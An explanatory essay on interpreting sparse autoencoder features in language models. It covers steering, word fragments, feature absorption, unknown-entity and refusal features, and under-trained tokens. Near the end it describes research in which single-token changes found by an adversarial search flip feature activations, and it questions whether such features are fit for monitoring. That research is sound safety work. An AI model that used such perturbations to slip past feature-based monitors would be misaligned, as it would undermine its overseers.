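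Suppose one feature identifies 60 of the 100 baseball posts and wrongly identifies 5 others, while a second identifies 95 and wrongly identifies 50 others. Ordinary F1 is slightly higher for the second feature (0.78 to 0.73), but the calibrated version is much higher for the first (0.57 to 0.27). Jørgensen and Hansen justify using the calibrated version by how people tag. A user may mention a topic without tagging it, so many apparent false positives come from brief mentions. A severe penalty for false positives favours a high threshold, at which only posts mainly about the topic count.

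They then dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with very low output scores, and kept the 50 best matches. Steering with these features scored close to AxBench's result for LoRA, and features from several forums matched it. Steering was still less effective than prompting, but most of the gap disappeared on the concept rating, the only rating that depends on the label.

Removing the output score from the procedure made only a modest difference. The remaining selection criteria all use the feature's activations, so input evidence alone predicted effects well in this case. The selected features also steered better than random ones when both kept their original Neuronpedia labels, so choosing features with clean activation patterns helped even without relabeling.

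This conflicts with Arad and colleagues' conclusion that activations do little to predict which features are good for steering. The two papers may have studied different kinds of features. Features with a high input score respond to particular words, such as "primary", which rarely repeat immediately. Jørgensen and Hansen required a feature to be active on at least 5% of a post's tokens, which favours features for topics. A post about baseball tends to stay on baseball, so a feature that is active throughout it could well help predict more words about baseball.

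Their result also comes from a very selective sample, since they kept only the 50 matches that looked best, from autoencoders with about 131,000 features each. An accurate input description evidently can predict a feature's effect closely, but the average description may do much worse. Tuning may also have helped, because they adjusted their settings to raise the concept rating in layer 32 on seven of the forums. They left layer 17 and the other four forums out of the tuning to check this.

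They also found answers that matched the label or came close to it, but that AxBench's judge had given a concept rating of 0. In a small trial, students tended to rate some answers more favourably than GPT-4o mini did. Some apparent failures of input descriptions could therefore be errors by the judge, but the trial was too small to estimate how many.

### Steering with many features

Researchers also choose features to steer with from their activations alone, without descriptions. They collect text with and without some property, such as positive sentiment, and pick the features whose activations differ most between the two. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) compared four such methods on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-2-7B.

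Ranking features by activation difference did identify useful ones. Steering Llama-2-7B with the features whose average activations differed most raised the detoxification success rate from 63% to 81%. But a higher rank didn't reliably mean a better feature. When Liu and colleagues increased the number of features from 100 to 1,500, success rose quickly at first and then levelled off or fell. They also replaced the lower half of the top 100 with features drawn at random from ranks 50 to 150, and some of the 32 resulting sets steered better than the original 100. The best of 32 attempts will often beat a single result by luck, though, which weakens this evidence.

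One method adds features whose output directions are similar to those of the top-ranked features, even if their activations differ less. Adding them raised the success rate for detoxification on Llama-2-7B from 81% to 85%, but made almost no difference on Gemma-2-2B. Where the addition helps, the output directions contain information about effects that the activation differences missed.

### Whether the tests are circular

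Output descriptions may do better in these comparisons partly because of how the output test works. The test amplifies the same direction that VocabProj used to write the description, then checks whether the resulting text fits that description. If amplifying a feature makes the model repeat "hair", a description based on a list that starts with "hair" will pass easily. TokenChange is even closer to the test, since both clamp the feature.

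The problem is most serious in one of Arad and colleagues' tests. They had the model continue 50 neutral openings while steering it, and counted how many of a feature's 20 most promoted tokens appeared in each text. Without a filter, the average was about 0.5 to 0.6 tokens per text. For features with an output score of at least 0.9, it was 1.1 to 1.4. But the output score is based on the same 20 tokens, so the test can't show that they describe the effect well. It does show that an effect on one prompt carries over to other prompts and to longer text, which is useful when choosing features.

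This objection applies less to VocabProj, because it uses no steered text and its predictions can fail, as they often do in early layers. A list of spellings of "primary" would not have predicted that the model would repeat "school". The input test has a similar bias, but it favors descriptions of activating text, because it judges them by whether they lead to text that activates the feature.

Circularity least affects the results in which a description written from one kind of evidence is tested against the other kind. Input descriptions were written without using the output direction, yet they passed the output test 49.2% of the time, against 33.3% by chance. This is good evidence that activating text contains some information about a feature's effects on the output. VocabProj's lead of about seven points over input descriptions is harder to interpret. Output descriptions may capture the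 concept better, or they may just contain more of the exact words that appear in the steered text.

### What an independent test would look like

To help separate these explanations, the researchers could remove every token on the feature's promoted list, along with its variants, from the steered texts before the judge reads them. If steering moves the model towards a concept, the remaining words should still suggest it. For example, a text about hair would probably also mention brushes or curls. If output descriptions lost their lead after this change, the lead would have come mostly from repeated words.

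A more independent test judges effects on a task where the correct change in behaviour is known in advance. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, built one for GPT-2 Small. The model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". To show what a perfect edit would do, they replace the prompt's activation with the one from a second prompt that has a different name in Mary's place. They then try to get the same result by editing the original activation, subtracting a few of its features and adding a few of the second prompt's.

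Makelov and colleagues chose these features without using descriptions, so that an autoencoder can do well even if nobody can interpret its features. They found that autoencoders had interpretable features for this task but gave less control over the model than a dictionary built from the known properties of the sentences. Autoencoders trained on the task's own sentences needed fewer changes than those trained on general text.

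The same setup could test descriptions by using them to choose which features to change. One language model would see only the input descriptions of the active features and pick a fixed number of features to remove or add, and another would do the same with only the output descriptions. The researchers would then measure how close each edit came to the perfect one. For a fair comparison, the task should require changing information that the edited model uses before it settles on an answer, such as which name occurs twice. Otherwise, output descriptions would again have an advantage, because they might include the name to be promoted.

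Such a comparison would also have to control the strength of the edits. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, compare methods at an equal shift in the model's output probabilities and judge them on sentiment and truthfulness. They choose features, strengths and test questions from separate parts of the data. With the same precautions, researchers could choose two features for each property, one by its input description and one by its output description, and compare how well they steer. They would measure success by results on the task, not by either description.

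## Word fragments and other tokens that say little alone

Most examples so far involve common English words, such as "primary", "hair" and "war", which are single tokens. Rarer words, many names and much text in non-Latin scripts take several tokens each. A feature for such a word may activate on a piece that means nothing alone, and its output direction may promote another such piece, so both kinds of description are harder to get right.

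### How a tokeniser splits words

Byte-pair encoding is the most widely used method for building a vocabulary. It starts with single characters or bytes, finds the two neighbouring tokens that occur together most often in a large corpus, merges them into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a set size. To encode new text, the tokeniser applies the same merges in the order it learned them. Common words end up as one token, while rare words stay in pieces. The merges depend only on frequency, so the pieces may not match the meaningful parts of a word.

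Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, give an example from the tokeniser of Llama 2, which has about 32,000 tokens. It splits "northeastern" into

_n | ort | he | astern

where the underscore stands for a space. The third piece joins the last letter of "north" to the first letter of "eastern", presumably because "he" is so common that its merge comes early. Neither "north" nor "east" survives, while "he" looks like a pronoun and "astern" like a word about ships. Capital letters matter too. "Hawaii" becomes "_Hawai" and "i", but "hawaii" becomes "_ha", "w", "ai" and "i".

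Tokenisers split words in other scripts into more pieces. Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Defragmenting Language Models*, ran the tokeniser of Qwen3, a recent open model, on the same texts in 111 languages. Hindi took more than four times as many tokens as English, and Odia, a language of eastern India, took about ten times as many.

If a character isn't in the vocabulary, many tokenisers split it into its UTF-8 bytes. Characters in Indic scripts take three bytes each. *Efficiency Measured in English* (Pramod, 2026) found that with TinyLlama, a small model that uses the Llama 2 tokeniser, words averaged 1.34 tokens in Latin script and 22.60 in Kannada script. On Odia text, 93.6% of the tokens were single bytes. MuRIL, a model whose vocabulary was built for Indian languages, needed only 1.75 tokens per Kannada word, so the high count comes from the vocabulary, not the script.

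### Why the last fragment stands for the word

In the language models discussed here, attention lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions. At "_n", the first token of "northeastern", many words are still possible. The word is complete only at "astern", so a feature for "northeastern" would normally activate there. A list of its activating tokens would repeat "astern", which suggests a feature about ships. Similarly, a feature for Hawaii would activate on "i" or "I". Sometimes the preceding text makes the word predictable, so the feature can activate earlier.

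In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested whether models form whole words at the last fragment. They took 10,000 English words that Llama 2 7B reads as two to four tokens, and made nonwords by shuffling the tokens between words. They then used a simple classifier to distinguish words from nonwords based on the residual stream at the last token. Its accuracy was little better than chance in the first few layers and reached 89% in layer 13 of 32. It reached only 61% when given the second-to-last token of longer words. If the classifier had only detected fragments that often occur together, that token should have worked nearly as well.

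They also tried to recover the word itself. They split single-token words by hand, turning "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and looked for the embedding vector closest to the stream vector at the last fragment. In layer 15, the closest vector was that of the original word more than 80% of the time. Words that always take several tokens have no such vector to compare with. For these, the researchers inserted the stream vector from the last fragment into a prompt and had the model repeat the word, much as self-explanation does with output directions. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the whole word in 64% of cases. For 22.6% of the words, no layer worked. The model may not represent those words as units, or the prompt may have failed to make the model produce them.

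Both attention and the MLP layers help combine fragments into a word. Kaplan and colleagues found that the last fragment attends strongly to the one before it in the first two or three layers and then largely ignores it. When they removed the MLP outputs that resembled the full word, which occurred in only about 5% of layers, the share of words they could recover fell from 85% to 18%. Removing random MLP outputs made little difference. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, found signs of the attention step in GPT-2's first-layer weights without running the model.

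Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, located the process more precisely. They split single-token words in Llama 2 7B and compared the stream at the last piece, near the end of the model, with the stream for the intact word. "_po" and "or" gave nearly the same vector as "poor", but "_err" and "or" did not match "error". They then copied only the second layer's attention output at "or" from the "poor" run into the "error" run. Over thousands of such pairs, this moved the final vector 53% of the way towards the vector for the word copied from. When two words shared their first piece instead, copying the attention output did almost nothing, but copying the output of the same layer's MLP closed 53% of the gap. So attention brings in the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the last one.

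The same two steps appeared in all twelve models tested, within roughly the first third of the layers. Kaplan and colleagues could not read out words until a few layers later, but the results are compatible because the information needed to build a word can be present before the residual stream resembles the finished word.

Kaplan and colleagues think the MLP looks the word up in a kind of memory. Busigin and Pinter disagree because scaling the MLP's output up or down changed the result smoothly, without a threshold. That seems weak evidence, since scaling a vector would have a smooth effect even if the MLP had retrieved it in a single step.

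A model can also fail to combine fragments into a word. When Busigin and Pinter split "advanced" into "_ad" and "vanced", the model continued much as it would after the intact word. When they split it into "_advance" and "d", the model predicted "raft" and "iet", as though "d" had begun a new word. A feature for "advanced" might therefore stay inactive on that "d". They tested only words that are normally a single token, so it is unclear how often this failure occurs with words that normally take several.

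A model can also combine fragments into a full word over several steps. The tokeniser splits "Layla" into "L", "ay" and "la". Mehta and colleagues decoded "Lay" at the middle token after the first layer, and "Layla" at the last token by the fifth. A feature partway through this process could represent a piece of a word that is itself neither a token nor a word.

Feucht and colleagues give the most direct reason to distrust activating tokens. They trained linear probes (simple classifiers) on the residual stream to identify the current token and its neighbours. In the early layers, the probes' accuracy dropped sharply at the last token of multi-token words, even for the current token, but not at other tokens. By the middle layers, a linear probe at the end of "northeastern" can no longer easily identify the current token as "astern". A feature that activates there is therefore more likely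 to be responding to the whole word than to the fragment.

This pattern holds on average, but it works poorly as a detector. When Feucht and colleagues used it to pick out words from text, they recovered fewer than 2% of the multi-token words. Still, it fits with other evidence. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* examined 3.5 million features from five models and found that those that activate on one vocabulary item and its variants are concentrated in layer 0. An input description that names a token is most likely to be correct in that layer.

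### Parts of characters

The problem also occurs within single characters, as with the Arabic-script feature that Bricken and colleagues described in 2023. Arabic made up 0.13% of their training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. The tokeniser often splits an Arabic character into two bytes, such as ث into D8 and AB. The feature then typically activates only on the last byte, and another feature activates on the first. A reader can tell almost nothing from the byte AB alone, since it also ends the encoding of the quotation mark «.

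The feature is therefore a real example of activating tokens that look unrelated to what it represents. It differs from the "northeastern" case because D8 at the start of a character already indicates Arabic script, so the model doesn't need the second byte to identify the script. The output direction suggests a better explanation for why the feature activates on the second byte. Besides whole Arabic characters, the feature mainly promotes D8 and D9, which begin the encodings of many Arabic characters and are useful predictions only when the previous character is complete.

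Automatic descriptions of such features can be wrong. For one GPT-2 feature, Neuronpedia shows a description from GPT-3.5 Turbo of mixed characters and symbols, "possibly indicating an issue with character encoding or decoding", and one from GPT-4o mini that reads "Arabic characters". If GPT-4o mini's is right, the other misidentifies pieces of Arabic letters as corrupted text. Neuronpedia's competing descriptions of a Gemma-2-9B feature are technical components, curly quotation marks and UTF-8 byte sequences. The tokens this feature promotes, such as "fortawesome", "colhead" and "verifyException", don't help to choose between them.

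### Features that write fragments

Output directions can also be hard to interpret when the tokens they promote are word fragments. Liu and Deng list the ten tokens that feature 16382 in layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B promotes most. Six are "ex" with different capitals and spacing, and the rest are "exh", "EXC", "eks" and "exc". The feature passes all three of their coherence tests, but short fragments with the same letters are bound to have similar spellings, and the list doesn't show what the feature is for. It might help the model write "ex-president", or begin rare words that start with "exh" or "exc". It could also represent a prefix shared by several languages, since "eks" begins the Norwegian word for "example". The feature's activating text might show which of these is right.

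Input and output descriptions can also both miss what a neuron does. Feucht and colleagues mention neurons in late layers, found in earlier work, that seem to turn a word back into tokens for output. Such a neuron might activate on "_st" and promote "rag" to help the model complete "straggler". An input description would list "_st" and an output description would list "rag", so neither would include the whole word.

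This happens because the unembedding has one vector for each vocabulary token and none for longer words. In a model with Llama 2's tokeniser, a feature that leads to "northeastern" can at first promote only "_n", which also begins many other words. "ort" becomes the right prediction one position later. Kaplan and colleagues could not use the logit lens on multi-token words for the same reason. Byte tokens are even less informative. All Odia, Kannada and Telugu characters start with the byte E0 in UTF-8, so features that start words in any of these scripts could all promote the same token.

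Methods that go beyond the next token avoid part of this problem. If steering makes the model write a whole word, the word appears in the text, as in the output test by Gur-Arieh and colleagues. Self-explanation can in principle name the word too. Kaplan and colleagues' success with inserted stream vectors gives some reason to think this can work, though a feature's output direction contains less information than the full stream.

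Another option is to extend the unembedding. Kaplan and colleagues used the decoded stream vectors to create new input and output vectors for multi-token words, and left the model's other weights unchanged. On Arabic Wikipedia, the extended model predicted correctly at these words 41.4% of the time, nearly always with the new whole-word token. The original model predicted the correct first fragment 41.3% of the time. On English Wikipedia, the extended model did somewhat worse than the original (28.4% versus 32.2%) and used the new tokens less. With an extended unembedding, the logit lens could list "northeastern" among a feature's promoted tokens. It would still miss any word that nobody had added, and the method can't add the words that Kaplan and colleagues failed to decode.

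### Where a feature activates and what causes it

Someone who favours input descriptions can reply that fragments mislead only a reader who sees each token alone. The model writing the description is usually given a whole passage, so if "astern" is marked inside "the northeastern coast", it can use the whole word.

This reply is largely right for words. Fragments are a bigger problem for measures that use single tokens, such as Arad and colleagues' input score, which compares activating tokens with promoted ones. A feature that detects "northeastern" and leads the model to write it again would peak on the word's last token, "astern", but promote its first, "_n", so it would score 0.

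The marked token still matters when the reader has wider context. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) shows a layer 0 feature that activates on "la" inside "naplaćuje" and on "li" inside "Søli". The feature appears to represent tokens that start with a lower-case "l". Someone who read only the full words would miss what they have in common. The reader needs both the token and its context, and the layer gives some indication of which matters more.

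Even a reader who sees the whole passage may not be able to tell which part activated the feature. In the acronym example from Ameisen and colleagues, the "say DAG" feature activates at the end of the prompt, but the words that cause this, "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", come earlier.

In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) studied this gap in an image model, which processes square patches of an image much as a language model processes tokens. One feature, which they call "Despair", was most active on a patch of background floor. Using attribution, which works backwards from the activation to estimate how much each patch contributed to it, they traced the activation to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. The feature also required a frowning face to activate.

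To test such estimates, they started from a blank image and restored the original patches one by one. Restoring them in order of attribution recovered the feature's activation much more effectively than restoring the most active patches first. But most features didn't behave like "Despair". The researchers inspected the first 100 features in each layer by hand. The share of features whose active patches were clearly in different places from the patches that caused the activation was highest in layer 22, at about 14%. Such features were rare in early layers.

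These figures may not hold for language models, and Han and colleagues leave text for future work. Attribution should be somewhat simpler in language models, because the cause can't come after the activating token. It would also suit word fragments well. At "astern", it should credit "_n", "ort" and "he", as the copying experiments by Busigin and Pinter suggest.

A more basic objection is that many properties belong to stretches of text rather than single tokens. For example, if a passage is in English or about baseball, that is true at every position in it. A standard autoencoder processes each position separately, and its sparsity penalty applies every time a feature is active. Training may therefore keep a feature for such a property active only where it improves the reconstruction most. The feature would then have a clear meaning for the passage as a whole but switch on and off within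 it for no apparent reason.

This argument comes from the training objective, not from an experiment, but it would explain why descriptions often fit the topic of a passage better than the exact tokens. If it is right, wider context would help a reader find the topic but not predict the positions where the feature activates. An autoencoder that could use earlier positions might do better, because it could mark a change of language once and leave the feature off until the next change.

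### Feature absorption

A feature can also be inactive on a token where its description says it should be active, even if the token is a complete word. Chanin and colleagues call one form of this "feature absorption". They studied whether autoencoders have features for a token's first letter, because the right answer is known for every token. Feature 6510 in layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B seemed to detect tokens that start with S, and it classified them fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.81. But it was inactive on "short", although the model can spell the word and a linear probe could detect the S.

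Another feature, 1085, was active instead. It responds to variants of "short", and its output direction also contains some of the probe's "starts with S" direction. Its cosine with that direction was 0.12, about a fifth of the value for feature 6510, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount. Ablating feature 1085 while the model was naming the first letter of "short" reduced the correct letter's lead over the others far more than ablating any other feature did. When the researchers first removed the "starts with S" component from its output direction, ablating it no longer had a significant effect.

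The sparsity penalty explains why training produces this arrangement. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have directions of length 1 at right angles to each other, and that the stream contains one unit of each. Two separate features would cost

1 + 1 = 2

under a penalty that multiplies each activation by the length of its output direction. A single feature that writes the sum of the two directions costs

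√(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41

and reconstructs the stream equally well. The "starts with S" feature then has to stay off for "short", because the autoencoder would otherwise add the S direction twice.

Chanin and colleagues reproduced this in a small artificial dataset with four known concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the autoencoder learned one feature for each. When one concept occurred only together with a broader one, the broader concept's feature was inactive whenever both were present. They also found absorption in every autoencoder they tested on language models, including hundreds built by others, and changing the size or sparsity didn't eliminate it. Bricken and colleagues may have seen an early case. Their Arabic feature was inactive on five examples of the prefix "al-", and another Arabic feature was active on all five.

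Absorption affects the two kinds of description differently. The output direction of feature 6510 still represents "starts with S", but that phrase is too broad as a description of the feature's inputs. "Short" describes the inputs of feature 1085 well but leaves out an effect on spelling. The output direction contains that effect, though a list of its most promoted tokens might not show it because the cosine is 0.12.

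Wider context can't correct the input description of feature 6510, because the description is based on passages where the feature is active, and these don't show that "short" is an exception. Testing the feature on a full list of words that start with S would reveal this exception. Such a list is easy to make for first letters, but nobody has a complete list of the passages on which a feature for deception should activate.

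## Inputs the model misreads or does not know

Absorption leaves a feature inactive on text that contains its concept. A feature can also activate on text where a reader finds no trace of the concept, either because the description is wrong or because the model has misread the text. Suppose a feature described as "verbs" activates on "waltzes" in "John danced waltzes across the room", where the word is a noun. A list of activating tokens would include "waltzes" in both cases, so it can't show which explanation is right. Detection scoring would count the sentence against the description even if the model had mistaken the word for a verb.

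### Harding's criteria

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, imagines BERT judging this sentence ungrammatical because it mistakes the noun for a verb. Testing that explanation requires an account of what it means for a model to represent a part of speech, and to misrepresent one. Harding divides the model into the part that produces an internal activation vector and the part that turns that vector into an output. She proposes three criteria for the activations to represent a property. They must carry information about the property, so that a probe trained on them can predict it on new inputs. The model must use this information to perform its task. Finally, the activations must be able to misrepresent the property on a particular input.

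An activation vector misrepresents an input if, when later layers process the vector in the usual way, the model treats the input as having a property it lacks. For example, the verb feature misrepresents the noun "waltzes" if later layers treat the word as a verb. If they treat it as a noun, the model has not misread the word, and the description of the feature is probably too narrow.

This supports the output-based view, because it makes the meaning of a feature on an odd input depend on how later layers use it. But Harding's first criterion also requires the activations to track the property across the task's inputs, so she doesn't claim that later layers alone determine the meaning. She wants her criteria to suit both philosophers who derive a state's content from what produces it and those who derive it from what uses it.

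Other accounts of representation treat mistakes differently. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts a nearly identical information criterion but leaves out misrepresentation because, it argues, representation and misrepresentation alone explain nothing. It also objects that a general account shouldn't depend on the choice of task. *Use and usability* (2026) shows that a mistake can instead depend on how information is encoded. If only linearly decodable information counts as usable, even the best linear decoder makes some errors, and these may count as misrepresentations. A feature's encoder could then be wrong about "waltzes" regardless of what later layers did. Harding's definition is more useful for explaining behaviour because it predicts the effects of interventions.

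### A test by ablation

The first of Harding's two interventions makes a property harder to decode from the activation vector. She measures this by the entropy of a probe's predictions, which is 0.08 bits when the probe gives "singular" a probability of 0.99 and 1 bit when it gives 0.5. If the model uses this information, its output should get worse in an expected way. After "the man with the children", for example, the probabilities of "is" and "are" should move from 99% and 1% towards 50% each. A switch to 99% for "was" would not show that the model uses the information, and neither would a general loss of confidence, which some features can cause without favouring any answer. The second intervention moves the vector towards the true property. If this improves the output, the original vector had misrepresented the input.

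A single feature makes the second intervention simple. If the concept is absent from the text, the correct activation is presumably zero, so ablating the feature corrects it. One can then decide between a wrong description and a misreading in three steps:

1. Ablate the feature on ordinary text that contains the concept, and record how the output changes.
2. On the odd text, check whether the model already behaves as though the concept were present.
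3. Ablate the feature there, and see whether the behaviour becomes right for the text.

If the model had taken "waltzes" for a verb, ablating the verb feature should make it more likely to accept the sentence.

The second step matters because ablation can affect the output even if the model was not acting on the concept. In the "New" and "York" example, ablation lowered the logit of "York" even though the stream contained no "York". The absence of an effect isn't decisive either, since other features may carry the same information. Harding also requires that an intervention leave other properties roughly unchanged. An absorbed feature would fail this requirement, because ablating the feature for "short" also removes part of "starts with S".

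Harding presents her interventions as an ideal that experiments should approximate. The three steps adapt these interventions to a single feature, and the experiments on unknown names come closest to carrying them out.

### Names the model does not recognise

Names that a model doesn't know have no wording in common, and differ from other names only in being unknown to the model. A model that detects such a name should be expected to decline to answer. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for features that respond to this difference in Gemma 2 models, and repeated the work on Llama 3.1 8B.

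They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and had the model complete facts about each, such as who directed a film. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They discarded the rest. For each feature, they then computed

s = (share of unknown names that activate it) − (share of known names that activate it)

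at the last token of the name. A feature active on 80% of unknown names and 10% of known ones would score 0.7. For features that respond to known names, they reversed the subtraction. They ranked features by their lowest score across the four types of entity, so a feature that worked only for films would rank low. They also excluded features that were active on more than 2% of random tokens. The scores rose through the early layers and levelled off at around layer 9.

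In Gemma 2 2B, the best known-entity feature activates on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine". The best unknown-entity feature activates on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", and also on "Wilson Brown", an ordinary name. A reader of the activating text might reasonably label the feature "obscure or invented names", but would have to know what the model can recall to see why the feature activates on one ordinary name and not another. Ferrando and colleagues also tested the features on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-entity features activated more often on these titles and the known-entity features less often.

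The researchers asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities. Steering with the unknown-entity feature made the model refuse almost every time, while steering with the known-entity feature slightly reduced refusals. Removing the unknown-entity direction from every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream sharply reduced refusals. The feature seems to act partly through attention. Certain heads in later layers, which retrieve facts about a name, attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Steering with the unknown-entity feature reduced this attention even when the name was known.

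The autoencoders, however, were trained on the base model, before the fine-tuning that taught the chat model to decline questions. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning repurposed an existing mechanism. If so, the same feature gained a new effect, while the description of the inputs that activate it could stay the same. Equating a feature's meaning with its effect would then imply that the meaning changed even though the feature did not.

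Another of their features shows how examples from a corpus can be misleading. They looked for features whose activation just before an answer differs between right and wrong answers. The best one in Gemma 2B's chat model separated them with an AUROC of 0.73, which means that it ranks a random wrong answer above a random right one about 73% of the time. In web text, this feature activates on sentences about undisclosed information, such as "The cause of the fire remains under investigation", but a question about a film contains no such sentence. The tokens the feature promotes also concern the unknown, so it might represent "unknown" in a sense that includes information the model itself lacks. This evidence is correlational and doesn't show that the model uses the feature when it answers.

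### A mistaken sense of familiarity

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used attribution graphs and a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features to find related features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They report that a group of "can't answer" features is active by default whenever a person asks the model a question. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group and seem to be active by default for any name. Familiar names activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress both groups. The model therefore answers a question about Michael Jordan but responds with an apology when the question is about the unfamiliar "Michael Batkin". When the researchers activated the known-answer features on the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport.

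The model made a real error when asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, naming a famous one that he didn't write. Several of the known-entity and known-answer features were weakly active. Inhibiting them substantially raised the activity of the "can't answer" features, and the model eventually refused.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the second and third steps of the test. The model was acting as if it knew the answer, and suppressing the features that represented knowing the answer corrected the behaviour. But this is a single example with a group of features, and the intervention probably went beyond ablation, since elsewhere in the paper inhibiting a feature means clamping it to a negative multiple of its value.

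Whether the features were wrong also depends on how one describes them. If they represent a name that the model recognises, they were correct for Karpathy, and the error arose in later layers, which used recognition of his name as a sign that the model knew his papers. If they represent knowing the answer, the features themselves were wrong. The experiment fits both descriptions. One could test which is right by asking about facts that the model knows about unfamiliar people and facts that it doesn't know about famous ones.

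Other interventions did not go as expected. Activating the unfamiliar-name features on the question about Michael Jordan was not enough to produce a refusal. Lindsey and colleagues also had to activate features much more strongly than on the original prompts to get interesting effects. They concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

### Whether the model relies on these features

*Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) gives a more serious reason for doubt. Che and Li retested the two features from Gemma 2 2B and reproduced the basic findings. On 800 test entities, the known-entity feature separated known from unknown names with an AUROC of 0.874, and the unknown-entity feature did so with 0.745. With the original steering method, the model declined to answer 79% of 400 questions about unknown entities, up from 33%.

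They then set the unknown-entity feature to the 95th percentile of its natural activations. This raised the share by only 1.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 4.2). A value beyond any natural activation raised it by 12 points. So the strong effect of steering appears mostly at activations the model never produces by itself.

In a second experiment, they paired 148 questions about unknown entities with similar questions about known ones. Let Y be how often the model declines to answer and Δ the difference in Y between the two sets. They measured

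installation = (Y on known names, with the feature value from the unknown name − Y on known names, unedited) / Δ

removal = (Y on unknown names, unedited − Y on unknown names, with the feature value from the known name) / Δ

Removal is very close to the third step of the test, because it replaces the feature's value on an unknown name with its value on a known one. Che and Li also tested directions computed without an autoencoder, by taking the difference between average activations on known and unknown names. The Llama direction had its own set of 400 pairs.

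| Tested at the last token of the name | Installation | Removal |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma unknown-entity feature | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Gemma known-entity feature | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Gemma direction | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Llama direction | 0.89 | 0.07 |

The full difference between the Gemma sets was 41 answers, so the values for the two features correspond to net changes of two to eight answers. All four confidence intervals include zero. Removing the Gemma direction had a much larger effect, so the model seems to use information about familiarity at this point, but most of that information lies outside these two features.

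A test with nicknames and abbreviations gave a similar result. Across 500 pairs of names, asking about the common name instead of the rare one (for example, "Battlefield Play4Free" instead of "BFP4F") raised accuracy by 11.2 points. Copying the whole residual stream vector from the common name into the question with the rare one recovered 10.6 points of this gain, while copying only the known-entity feature's value recovered none.

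These results are compatible with the large fall in refusals that Ferrando and colleagues saw after removing the direction from the model's weights. That edit affects every layer and position, while Che and Li edited one token at one layer. In their control, which used a direction for refusing instructions, editing one token at one layer reduced refusals by 6 points, while ablating the direction everywhere reduced them by 45. Later layers may also have compensated for Che and Li's edit.

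Che and Li cite two other audits from 2026 that also separate detection from control. Galeone and colleagues found that detecting invented entities and steering refusals can involve different directions. Vicentino repeated the work on a Qwen model. Steering with a single feature didn't make the model's confidence more accurate, and ablating several features increased hallucination.

Unknown names are therefore weaker evidence for output descriptions than the first results suggested. The description "unknown entity" still predicts fairly well when the feature activates. The output description, "makes the model decline to answer", fits the feature's effect under strong steering, but there is little evidence that the feature ordinarily has this effect.

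### Tokens barely seen in training

A model's vocabulary can contain tokens that rarely occur in its training text, for example because the developers built the tokeniser from different data. The best known is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username that Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins made famous in a 2023 blog post. When asked to repeat it, GPT models could produce an unrelated word. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) develops automatic methods for finding such under-trained tokens in other models.

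Under-trained tokens may activate features for no reason that a description could capture, though this is an argument rather than an experimental result. Training has barely adjusted the embedding of such a token, so the residual stream at that position starts from an almost arbitrary vector, which may happen to point along some feature's encoder direction. When a feature activates on a word fragment, the surrounding word usually explains why.

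Gur-Arieh and colleagues activated dead features with single tokens. If some of those tokens were under-trained, the activations may have been accidental. Output descriptions have a similar weakness, because an under-trained token's unembedding vector may also align with a feature's output direction by chance, which would put the token in the feature's list of promoted tokens.

The ablation test would suit these tokens well. If the model repeats one of them as another word while a feature for that word is active, ablating the feature should stop the substitution. If it does, the model had in effect misread the token. If the substitution continues, the activation was probably accidental.

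### Small changes to the input

An adversary can also look for inputs that activate the wrong features. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, changed one token at a time, either by replacing a word or by adding one at the end. They adapted a search method for finding prompts that make models produce harmful text. In some tests they tried to switch a chosen feature on or off. In others they tried to make one text's features resemble those of an unrelated text, measured by the share of the most active features that the two had in common. In one example, replacing a single token doubled that share.

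They tested Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models on harmful requests, news headlines, film reviews and descriptions of art and science. Tiny changes to the input altered feature activations in most settings "without notably affecting the base LLM's activations". They conclude that features may be unsuitable for monitoring a model unless researchers first make them less sensitive to noise.

This result adds a third explanation for a feature that activates on the wrong text. The autoencoder may have misrepresented the model's internal state, even though the feature's description is right and the model read the text correctly. Later layers take the residual stream as input, so if it has hardly changed, they are unlikely to behave as if a new concept were present, even though different features are active. The second step of the ablation test would reveal this, because the model's behaviour would not match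 the newly active feature.

However, a small overall change to the stream could still lie along a direction that later layers depend on, so the outputs need to be compared as well. Li and colleagues also assume that changing one token alters the meaning only slightly. Some of their headlines have only five to ten tokens, and replacing one token could change the headline's subject, so some of the changes in features may have been correct.

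### When later layers also go wrong

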